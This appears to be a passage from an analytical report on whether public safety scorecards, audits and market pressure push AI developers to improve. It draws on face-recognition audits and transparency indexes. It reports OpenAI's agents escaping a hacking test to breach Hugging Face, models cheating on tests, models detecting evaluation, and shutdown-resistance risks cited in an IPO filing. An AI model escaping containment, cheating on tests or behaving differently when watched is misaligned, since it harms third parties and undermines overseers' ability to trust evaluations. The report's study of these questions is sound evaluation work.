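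Growth in overall use could also hide the effect of a poor safety score. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, reports that weekly use tripled between August 2025 and February 2026, a rise of about 4.4% a week. If a poor score reduced use of a developer's models by 10%, growth at that rate would restore the total in less than three weeks. A researcher would therefore have to compare market shares instead of total use.

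None of these studies tested whether safety affects demand, so they would not have detected any influence it had on buyers. Demirer and colleagues looked at price, speed, delay and the amount of text a model can read at once. Lisk controlled for whether a model was open and up to date, and for its rating on Arena, a website where people vote for the response they prefer.

The table compares five developers on safety, popularity with Arena's voters, and usage. The Arena ratings come from Stanford HAI, and the usage figures come from Lisk.

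| Developer | AI Safety Index score, July 2026 (out of 4.0) | Arena rating, March 2026 | Among the three most used on OpenRouter, August 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1,503 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1,481 | No |
| Google | 2.01 | 1,494 | Yes |
| xAI | 0.65 | 1,495 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1,424 | No |

Anthropic's Arena rating was only eight points above xAI's, which means that voters would prefer Anthropic's response about 51% of the time. Yet xAI was one of the three most used developers on OpenRouter, which we might not expect if buyers used safety to choose between equally capable models. This is weak evidence, because the usage figures are older than these grades and xAI may have attracted customers with lower prices. OpenRouter also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, so it understates OpenAI's popularity.

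Stanford HAI expects cost, speed, reliability and suitability for particular fields to matter more as the leading models converge in capability. It doesn't list safety, although safety should in principle matter more too, since buyers have less reason to accept an unsafe model when others are similarly capable.

### The move to cheaper models

Lisk found that buyers mostly switched between models of the same kind, open or closed. When one model's price rose by 10%, use of others of its kind rose by about 1.3% on average, but use of the other kind rose by less than 0.1%. If buyers reacted to safety scores in the same way, a customer who left a low-scoring open model would usually move to another open one. The open models had the worst results on Gray Swan's tests, so the replacement might not be much safer.

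Many buyers have since moved to open models anyway. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research that closed models handled roughly 80% of the text on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.23 for open models. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American developers handled only 23% of the text, although their total use had continued to grow. The two shares don't cover exactly the same models, but that difference is much too small to explain the fall.

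This is one of the largest shifts in the data, and it went towards the group of models with the worst safety results. Buyers probably wanted lower prices and were willing to accept whatever level of safety came with them, so the shift doesn't mean that they wanted less safety.

Estimates of how strongly buyers react to price depend on what is being compared. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's own study, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. Better models tend to cost more and attract more users, which would hide much of the effect of price. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, and found that a 10% lower price went with about 11% more use. A host that raised its price by 10% to pay for a safety check could therefore lose about a tenth of its business, unless customers valued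 the check.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to loosen its safeguards on military use of its Claude models. It lost its Pentagon contract on February 27, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States the next day, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). OpenAI had taken Anthropic's place in a deal worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026).

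*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports figures from the app analytics company Sensor Tower. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, and on Monday they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Some of the new users paid, since Claude's subscription revenue through the app rose by 28% and then 25% on the first two days.

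ChatGPT's daily users in the United States still fell by only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website fell by 17%, but Lee seems to compare a Sunday with the Monday before it, and people who use ChatGPT for work may visit less at weekends. ChatGPT's mobile audience was also 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude's daily US users grew by about 27% from Friday to Sunday. If the same ratio held in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a percent of its mobile users there even if every new Claude user had abandoned it.

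Organisers of the QuitGPT boycott claimed that 2.5 million people had taken part. FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this figure included people who had only pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have made up under 0.3% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users. 9to5Mac later wrote that the backlash had "briefly" put Claude at the top of the App Store.

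Claude was already growing fast before the contract ended. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* reports that web visits to Claude rose by 43% in February, nearly all of which fell before the contract's end. ChatGPT's visits fell by 6.5%, but February has almost 10% fewer days than January, so its visits per day probably increased. Lee also mentions that Anthropic had recently made it easier to import memories, which would have helped people switch. Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, may have contributed too, since it led the Arena ratings in March.

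People's motives are also unclear. Some may have chosen Claude as a political protest, since President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Others may have objected to any work for the military, which is different from preferring a safer model. The sudden jump on the weekend of the dispute is still good evidence that a widely reported story about safeguards can make some consumers switch. A letter grade in a think tank's report attracts much less attention and gives people no obvious opponent.

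Anthropic's revenue doesn't show how much the dispute helped. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled after the dispute. A few days of extra app downloads can't explain most of an increase that large.

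### After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents accessed the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21 and said its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

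If customers had punished OpenAI, Anthropic might have gained, because it was a close competitor with the best overall safety grade. But thezvi writes that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which began ten days before the break-in. He attributes this mainly to the models, because people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentions claims that demand is usually weak in those months.

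Customers' reaction could have been too small to show up in quarterly revenue. Some companies may have wanted to leave OpenAI but had contracts that ran into the following year. The incident also gave customers little reason to fear for themselves, since it happened in a test and harmed another company.

Another of thezvi's explanations fits this distinction between harm to customers and harm to others. He says Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention, the developer's storage of what customers send. If those problems deterred buyers, they were acting on a risk to their own information while apparently paying less attention to the break-in.

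### Investors

Investors could reward a safer developer by funding it on better terms. Stanford HAI notes that major American technology stocks temporarily lost over a trillion dollars in value after DeepSeek released its R1 model, because investors feared that cheaper training would hurt existing businesses. They were reacting to cost and competition rather than safety, and DeepSeek was among the companies that later failed the AI Safety Index.

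Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public has given investors much more safety information. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings that its models could resist being shut down or take actions users never intended. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as an academic quoted by CBS News points out, partly because they can be sued for leaving something out. The warnings therefore don't show that investors asked for them. In thezvi's reading, the filing plays down both the dangers and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

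Investors have put $141 billion into Anthropic, by thezvi's count. They may have valued its reputation for safety, but its rapidly growing sales would be enough to explain the investment. Better evidence that investors act on safety information would be a fund that refused to invest in a developer because of its safety score, or a lender that charged a developer more for the same reason.

A weaker developer may also have income that doesn't depend on the safety of its models. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, the company behind xAI's Grok models. Payments that large could fund a developer for years, even if a poor safety grade drove away many of its chatbot's users.

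### Insurers

Insurers have a more direct financial interest in safety, because they pay some of the claims when a system does harm. So far, many are limiting their exposure to AI in general. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard contract terms, available since January 2026, that let American insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. Under the main form, the insurer doesn't pay for injuries or property damage caused by generative AI. The exclusion applies to all generative AI, so a business wouldn't regain coverage by choosing a developer with a better safety score.

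The number of insurers that apply such exclusions is less certain. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American each asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, but that AIG said it had "no plans to implement" the change. In the same article, Aon's Kevin Kalinich said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. A good average safety score would do little to reassure an insurer worried about that.

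Some insurers sell policies for AI risks, and these come closer to rewarding safety. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base these policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors, which amounts to an audit. An insurer that tests a product itself may have little use for a published score, but the developer still has a reason to do well on the insurer's test. The article doesn't report how much a good result lowers the premium.

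Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays up to $50 million. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount and a safer one has a 0.4% chance. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, their annual premiums would be $500,000 and $200,000. Saving $300,000 a year could influence a small company, but Anthropic took in that much about every two and a half minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The leading developers want billions of dollars of cover, and the head of one specialist insurer told Hindustan Times that nobody sells it.

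Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises big insurance question*. Insurance premiums are therefore least able to put pressure on developers over the harms that worry many safety researchers most.

### Employees and government purchasers

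The argument that employees will reward safer developers still rests largely on indirect evidence, such as Johnson's study of dangerous workplaces and the attitude surveys that Delaney and colleagues cite. To test this for AI, researchers could check whether candidates rejected more job offers from low-scoring developers after a scorecard came out. A resignation over safety would be weaker evidence, because employees usually know far more about their company than its grade shows.

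Employees can also have formal power over a developer. According to thezvi, Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. They could use that power to defend safety work or to protect the value of their shares.

In the best-documented decision by a government buyer, the United States penalised Anthropic, which had refused to relax its safeguards. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses" as a result.

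The government may have objected to Anthropic itself as much as to its terms. OpenAI claimed that its Pentagon contract contained the safeguards Anthropic had wanted, 9to5Mac reported. If so, the Pentagon accepted terms from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic, which later received the best safety grade, lost the work.

Another government, or another American administration, could instead reward safety through its purchases, for example by requiring a minimum safety score in its tenders. But government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. If the share is similar for other developers, a safety requirement would put little of their income at risk unless it also applied to the many private companies that sell to the government.

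## Repeated tests of AI products after their developers were named

Even if few buyers act on safety scores, a developer might improve because a tester has named it publicly. The most direct evidence comes from tests of face-analysis software. Researchers tested three companies' products in 2017, published the results with the companies' names in early 2018, and tested the products again that August.

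### The Gender Shades audit and its follow-up

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru carried out the first test, an audit called Gender Shades. It covered software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that classifies a face as male or female. In their set of photographs, 44.6% of the faces were women's and 46.4% had darker skin. Some earlier test sets had as few as 5.4% darker-skinned faces, so poor results for that group could go unnoticed. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women.

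*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported that within seven months of the first audit, all three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The follow-up also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives each company's overall error rate and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups it classified best and worst.

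| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Face++ | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

IBM had the worst overall result of the three companies in 2017 and was the first to release a new version, after 66 days. Microsoft and Face++ took about 190 days. IBM's overall error rate fell by 7.7 percentage points and Microsoft's by 5.7, but Microsoft's had started at only 6.2%. As a proportion of its original error rate, IBM's reduction was 64%, compared with 84% for Face++ and 92% for Microsoft. IBM improved a great deal but still had the highest error rate of the three.

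Regression to the mean probably explains little of the three companies' improvement. Buolamwini and Gebru chose them mainly for their market share and influence, before anyone knew how they would score, so there is no reason to think all three were unlucky in 2017.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is much weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested them in 2017. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.37% in August 2018, but the data don't show whether it had changed over the previous fifteen months. It could have stayed the same, or it could have fallen from 50%, which would be a larger improvement than IBM's even though nobody had named Amazon.

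The researchers also did not choose the two companies at random. They added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon because of news that police were using its software. Kairos had clearly noticed the publicity, so it is a poor example of a company that publicity didn't reach.

The unnamed companies' results are still some evidence that the audit had an effect. Their overall error rates in 2018 were about the same as the named companies' rates in 2017. If better methods were improving products across the industry, we would expect Amazon, which is about as large as IBM and Microsoft, to have benefited too. The audit probably sped up the named companies' work, but nobody can say by how much.

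It is harder to say whether publicity or private feedback caused the improvements. The auditors sent the companies an anonymised version of the paper on December 19, 2017, and the first press report naming them appeared on February 9, 2018. If IBM's 66 days are counted from the private notice, its new version came out two weeks after that report, so IBM had probably started work before it. But IBM also knew that publication was coming, so it may have been responding to the feedback, the prospect of publicity, or both.

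These companies also had an unusually good reason to fix this fault, because a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on darker-skinned women is a better classifier. IBM and Microsoft both implied that more varied training data would fix it. The result is weaker evidence that disclosure motivates developers to adopt safeguards that reduce their sales, such as refusing requests that some customers want answered.

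### Improvement on the audited task

After the follow-up named Amazon, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai in October 2019 using photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai. The test included guessing a person's age to within eight years, a task on which nobody had publicly audited these companies. As before, the gaps are measured between the best-served and worst-served groups.

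| Company | Publicly audited on gender before? | Gap on gender (points) | Gap on age (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | No | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Amazon's gap on gender had been 31.4 points on the earlier photographs in 2018. A year after that result, it was close to perfect, at least on the task for which it had been criticised. The two sets of photographs aren't directly comparable, and celebrities may be easier to classify because their pictures are common in training data. But Clarifai did badly on the same celebrities, so easier photographs can't fully explain Amazon's improvement.

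Microsoft and Amazon were both far worse at estimating age for darker-skinned women than for the group they served best. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may only motivate companies to fix the tasks that the audits cover. The multitask model would predict this, but the evidence doesn't show that the companies took effort away from age estimation. There was no earlier age test to compare with, so their results might have been just as bad before. Each group also contained only 20 people, so a few who look unusually young for their age could shift the figures noticeably.

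Clarifai's smaller gap on age doesn't show that its system was good, either, because a system can have a small gap between groups by serving all of them badly. Clarifai guessed correctly only 55% of the time overall, compared with 74% for Microsoft.

Later audits of commercial face recognition found that disparities had persisted since the first audit, according to *Two-Face* (2021). In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. *Two-Face* counts IBM's exit as a positive effect of the audits. The audits may well have contributed, but the timing suggests that the protests mattered more. IBM had the worst result of the three companies in the first audit, so its exit resembles that of some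 of the weakest village schools in Pakistan.

### Two decades of public face-recognition tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has regularly tested face-recognition software for about two decades and publishes accuracy results beside the developers' names. In its search test, the software gets a photograph and has to find the same person in a database of up to 12 million people. NIST counts a miss if the right person isn't the first result.

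In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) repeated a 2013 test exactly and found that the best software missed about one-twentieth as many matches as the best software of 2013. At least 28 of the roughly 40 developers taking part had overtaken that earlier software, including many that must once have been well behind it.

Publicity is unlikely to be the main reason. NIST was already testing these companies between 2010 and 2013, when the leading developer cut its misses by about 30% and the other active developers cut theirs by around 10%. Progress sped up when developers switched to deep neural networks, and Grother and colleagues attribute the gains to that switch. Researchers running a before-and-after study that started in 2013 could easily have credited the public ranking instead.

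The weakest developers did not generally catch up. In 2018, error rates still ranged from a few tenths of one percent to more than 50%, depending on the developer, and Grother and colleagues wrote that some of the software should not be used at all. The weakest developers had access to the same published research on neural networks as everyone else, and they knew NIST would name them.

Some companies improved quickly. NIST ran three rounds of tests in 2018 and gave developers technical feedback between them. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), ten developers at least halved their misses in the four months between the second and third rounds, while some others got slightly worse. The most striking improvement was by the Japanese company NEC. In June, it missed 3.20% of searches, about seven times as many as Microsoft. By October, it missed 0.31%, compared with Microsoft's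 0.52%.

NEC's rise is a poor model for weak developers in general, though. It had led in 2010 and 2013, so it already had the expertise. Its October software also took much longer than its June software to prepare photographs for searching, so NEC may have gained some of its accuracy by giving up speed.

Changes in who takes part can also alter the average error rate. Seven developers dropped out between the second and third rounds, and nine joined. If 40 developers had an average error rate of 10%, and seven of them with error rates of 40% left, the average would fall to 3.6% without anyone improving. From autumn 2019, NIST also required developers to show high accuracy on a simpler test, comparing two photographs, before they could enter the search test. This is a sensible use of NIST's time, but it removes the least accurate companies from the results, which someone comparing later reports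 with earlier ones could mistake for improvement.

The test itself can also change. NIST (2021) describes removing unsuitable images, such as photographs of tattoos and of faces printed on T-shirts. This lowered every algorithm's miss rate, although the software had not changed. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) mentions a policy of listing only two algorithms per developer, so anyone who wants to follow one company has to consult old editions.

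More recent results suggest the order at the top is fairly stable. Biometric Update's *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers* reported in July 2024 that match rates were still improving and the top performers were mostly the same. In March 2026, the leaders were mostly the same as in January, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The exception was the American company ROC, whose new software had the fourth-lowest error rate in one category.

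NIST's record shows that some named laggards catch up, some leave and some stay behind. It can't show how many would have done the same without publicity, because no group of developers received only private scores. Some companies that claim to do face recognition never took part, so their progress is unknown. Face recognition companies also have a stronger incentive to improve than developers have in AI safety, because accuracy is what their customers are paying for.

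### Following language-model developers

Safety tests of language models are much harder to use in this way. Vidgen and colleagues left out the models' names in the trial version of the MLCommons benchmark because it was preliminary, so nobody can use its results to track whether a low scorer later improved. Leaving out the names also removed the pressure that naming several competitors at once is supposed to create, as the Gender Shades audit deliberately did.

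Even if developers are named, a researcher needs two scores from the same test to say that a weak developer has improved, and safety tests keep changing. The trial version identified 13 categories of hazard but tested only seven, and Vidgen and colleagues planned to add new hazards, revise their definitions and improve the questions. A developer that did well on the original seven could get a lower score once the test covered the rest, even if its models were no less safe. A weak developer's score could just as easily rise without any improvement in safety if its models did well in the new categories.

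NIST's method is one solution. Grother's team tested the 2018 software on both the old and the new photographs, and miss rates were about twice as high on the new ones across most of the range. Without that overlap, a developer that had halved its errors would have appeared not to have improved. A publisher of AI safety scores could likewise run last year's models on this year's questions. This is straightforward for open-weight models, which anyone can keep. Developers may withdraw closed models, so the publisher would have to run this comparison while both versions were still available.

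Results also depend on which model represents the company. In Gray Swan's tests, one of Google's Gemini 4 models cheated more than twice as often as another released the same month. A study that tested one this year and the other next year would show a large change at Google even though none had occurred. Tracking every model a developer offers, or weighting the models by usage, would avoid this.

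For these reasons, the evidence on whether repeated testing improves weak language-model developers is much thinner than the evidence on face recognition. A publisher that wants to measure this will need to keep the developers' names, the questions and the models from the first round onward.

### How a rising score can mislead

Even in a clean series of tests, scores can rise without the model becoming safer, most simply if the developer trains on the test questions. Vidgen and colleagues published all 43,090 of their test prompts and warn that published prompts can end up in the web pages that developers collect as training data. A developer could also tune its model to the test on purpose.

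If a model responds unsafely to a share u of new requests, and training has fixed its answers to a share k of the test's questions, then

measured unsafe rate = (1 − k) × u.

A model that responds unsafely to 20% of new requests will score 6% on a test if its developer has trained it to answer 70% of the questions safely. A weak developer could therefore rank above a competitor whose real rate is 10%, even though the weak developer's model responds unsafely to new requests twice as often.

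Selective reporting can make a product look better even when nobody has seen the test questions. IBM ran its own version of the Gender Shades test and announced an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women. The independent follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident, which left out many of the hard ones. Reporting confident answers separately can be reasonable, since a user might ignore the rest. But the two figures measure different things, and a reader who saw only IBM's would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

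A developer can also test many versions in private and publish the best result. If ten versions are equally safe and chance moves each one's score with a standard deviation of three points, the best of the ten will on average score about 4.6 points above their true level. A company that can afford to test ten versions gains more from this than one that can afford two, so the practice may favour large developers over small ones. NIST limits it in its ongoing test by accepting new software from a developer no more than once every four months. In its 2018 search test, NIST accepted up to seven algorithms in total from each developer and published results for as many as seven from a single company, not just the best one.

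Some safety scores rise because models become more capable. A more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised dangerous request, or give more accurate medical advice, even if its developer did no extra safety work. Users still benefit, but the improvement isn't a response to the scorecard. A rough correction is to compare each model with others of similar capability. If 10 extra points of capability usually go with 5 extra points of safety, a model that gains 20 points of capability should gain about 10 points of safety anyway. If its safety score rises by 12, only 2 points are left to explain. This correction can subtract too much if the most capable developers also do the most safety work, because it would remove some of the gains that work produced.

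Greater capability can also lower a safety score. A weak model that can't write working malicious code will pass a test for it, but may start to fail as it improves. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a developer can train a model to recognise the style of a jailbreak and refuse anything written that way, even a harmless request. The model's score against known jailbreaks would rise, but it would also refuse users who innocently asked for a role-play. Adding harmless requests in the same style to the test would expose this.

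Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Most of the early MLCommons questions were written from templates, which repeat the same phrasing thousands of times and could make a test easier to recognise. The formula above still applies if k is the share of dangerous questions to which the model responds safely only because it detects signs of a test. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use gave some reason for optimism about this, but other developers' models may behave differently.

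### What hidden questions can and can't do

Publishers usually guard against tuning by keeping the questions secret. Vidgen and colleagues argue that describing the hazards clearly but hiding the exact prompts forces developers to make their models safer across the whole category, because they can't prepare for particular questions. They also consider releasing part of the test, delaying publication by perhaps six months, and retiring questions that may have leaked.

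The full MLCommons benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set, according to Maple and colleagues. Comparing results on the two sets can also reveal tuning. If a developer's unsafe rate falls from 20% to 6% on the practice questions but only from 20% to 17% on equally difficult official ones, most of the apparent progress probably came from preparing for the test. The practice set matters particularly for weak developers, which may need to see examples of their failures before they can fix them, and a completely secret test would give them only a poor score.

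When test questions are kept secret, outside researchers can't check them for errors or bias, and a developer with a poor grade can claim that the test was unfair. Independent reviewers could settle some of these disputes by checking the questions without publishing them.

Test material is also harder to keep secret for language models than for face recognition. NIST runs developers' software on its own computers, so the photographs never leave the agency. Most closed language models run on the developer's servers, so a tester has to send the questions there, and the developer could train on them before the next round. A tester can ask the developer to agree by contract not to do this, but using new questions in each round is safer, provided that the tester also runs some old models on them.

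A developer could still improve only on the subjects that the test covers. The celebrity test was new, so Microsoft and Amazon could not have closed their gender gaps by memorising it, yet both had gaps of about 29 points on age. A publisher could add a few unannounced tasks each year, much as Bevan and Hood recommended for hospital inspections. A weak developer would then have to improve more broadly to be sure of a better score, which might be hardest for a small company with few safety staff.

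## Repeated scorecards of AI companies

Two scorecards have graded AI developers by name over several editions, so they offer a more direct check on whether weaker developers catch up. Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and the Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index. Their latest editions appear to be from December 2025 and July 2026. An older index of internet and telephone companies adds interviews in which staff explained why their companies had changed.

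### Three years of transparency scores

The Stanford index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its main AI model. These include where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used and how it tested for risks. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

The table lists the 13 companies that Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored in the third edition.

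| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |

Companies with low transparency scores in 2023 generally gained the most by 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that all eight companies scored in both editions improved, by an average of 19 points. The four that started lowest (Amazon, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Google) gained about 25 points on average, roughly twice as much as the other four. Hugging Face and its partners were a large exception, gaining 32 points despite starting near the top.

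Regression to the mean probably explains little of this. Two researchers scored the items independently and disagreed on about 15% of them. Even if they had settled every disagreement by coin toss, a company's total would typically have been off by only about two points.

In 2025, the low scorers no longer improved more than the high scorers. Of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, the four with the lowest 2024 scores lost about seven points on average, while the four with the highest gained about two. Mistral, which had been in the middle, lost 37 points.

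Six companies appeared in all three editions, and their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Amazon gained 27 points and AI21 Labs gained 41, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Meta and OpenAI went from the two most transparent of the six to the two least. We would expect regression to the mean to narrow the gap between high and low scorers, but not to reverse their order.

These six are the companies that stayed. Of the three companies that scored 25 or less in 2023, AI21 Labs and Amazon stayed, but Inflection declined to take part in 2024. Adept, which had the lowest score in 2024, at 33, does not appear in the 2025 edition. Looking only at the companies that stayed may therefore make low scorers in general seem more responsive than they were.

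### The rise in 2024

In 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published. In 2024, they asked the companies to submit reports on the same 100 items, then published the reports. In these reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 items each. This added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of its 21-point rise.

The May 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index assessed AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI on the same models as in 2023, so only their disclosures could have changed. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta six and OpenAI one. The process gave the public new information. For example, AI21 Labs published the first model card for Jurassic-2. OpenAI's only change was to clarify its position on detecting text written by its own model.

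The remaining third of the rise could have several causes, including information that researchers overlooked in 2023. In 2025, the team ran an AI agent alongside its own search for six companies, and the agent found relevant information that people had missed on an average of 13 items per company. Not all of it would have earned a point, but the team searched without an agent in 2023, so some companies may have gained points in 2024 just by telling the researchers where to look.

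Bommasani and colleagues also made a comparison modelled on the follow-up to the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis systems. If public scores in 2023 had led companies to improve, those companies should have done better in 2024 than companies scored for the first time. The eight returning companies scored only about one point higher than the six newcomers. In the Gender Shades follow-up, by contrast, the newly tested companies did much worse than those named in the original audit.

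The comparison has weaknesses. The newcomers had agreed to take part, whereas five of the 19 companies the researchers approached did not. The newcomers could also read the list of indicators from 2023. But the result gives no sign that a bad public score the year before motivated companies. A direct request for information that would be published seems to have been enough for the newcomers.

Before publishing the 2025 edition, the researchers sent each company its provisional results and invited a reply. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 19 items, and the average score rose by nearly ten points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. The invitation to reply could explain these changes, but the companies also knew that their final scores would soon be public.

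### The fall in 2025

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 index, 55 were new, 36 were modified and nine stayed the same. Many indicators became stricter. For example, in 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The list of companies also changed, and this had a larger effect on the average. For the nine companies in both editions, the average fell six points, from 55 to 49, compared with 17 points for all companies. Most of the remaining drop came from the addition of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged about 22, and the absence of Hugging Face, which had scored 85. The six-point drop reflects both stricter questions and real changes in what companies disclosed.

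Some of the decline in scores came from companies disclosing less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it trained on. Meta had published a technical report describing which behaviours it restricted in Llama 2, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

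Companies also cooperated less in 2025, when seven of the 23 approached submitted reports, compared with 14 of 19 in 2024. The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that did not submit one, including Mistral and Anthropic. Companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25.

Part of this gap may exist because companies that decline to write a report are also more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked six items that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its code or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points, and the others averaged 3.5. That gap is much smaller than the one in total scores, so companies probably lose many points by not submitting a report. Anthropic, however, lost only five points between editions without submitting one, although its staff did discuss the provisional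 scores with the researchers.

A company that would score low could still avoid a bad result by not taking part. xAI did not submit a report in 2024 and received no score, but in 2025 the researchers scored it anyway and it tied for last place. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025 and was not included in the index. Apple and Nvidia also declined. Declining would have been harder if readers treated an absence as a bad sign, as the theory of unravelling assumes.

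### How much of the index concerns safety

Most of the 100 points have little to do with safety, so a company can rank low overall while disclosing a fair amount about risk. OpenAI scored 35 overall but earned 60% of the points for disclosing risks and 80% of those for describing its model's safeguards. Writer scored 72 overall but earned 40% of the points in each area.

Companies also tend to earn the easiest points first. In 2024, 12 of 14 developers described the risks of their models, but only five reported tests for unintentional harm and four for deliberate misuse. In 2025, 12 of 13 published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks and published the results by the time of release. Publishing good capability results helps a company sell its model, whereas publishing bad risk results could help someone sue it.

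The index has nevertheless led some companies to publish useful safety information. Wan and colleagues cite earlier research on 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' parameters from theft. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies described their measures, and Wan and colleagues say the index prompted some of these disclosures. The descriptions don't show that the measures work, but they allow outsiders to question them.

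### Companies that sell to businesses

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were far more transparent in 2025 than those that also or mainly serve consumers. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer averaged 68 points. Seven companies that sell to both businesses and consumers, including OpenAI and Google, averaged 30. Meta and Midjourney, which the researchers classed as consumer companies, averaged about 23.

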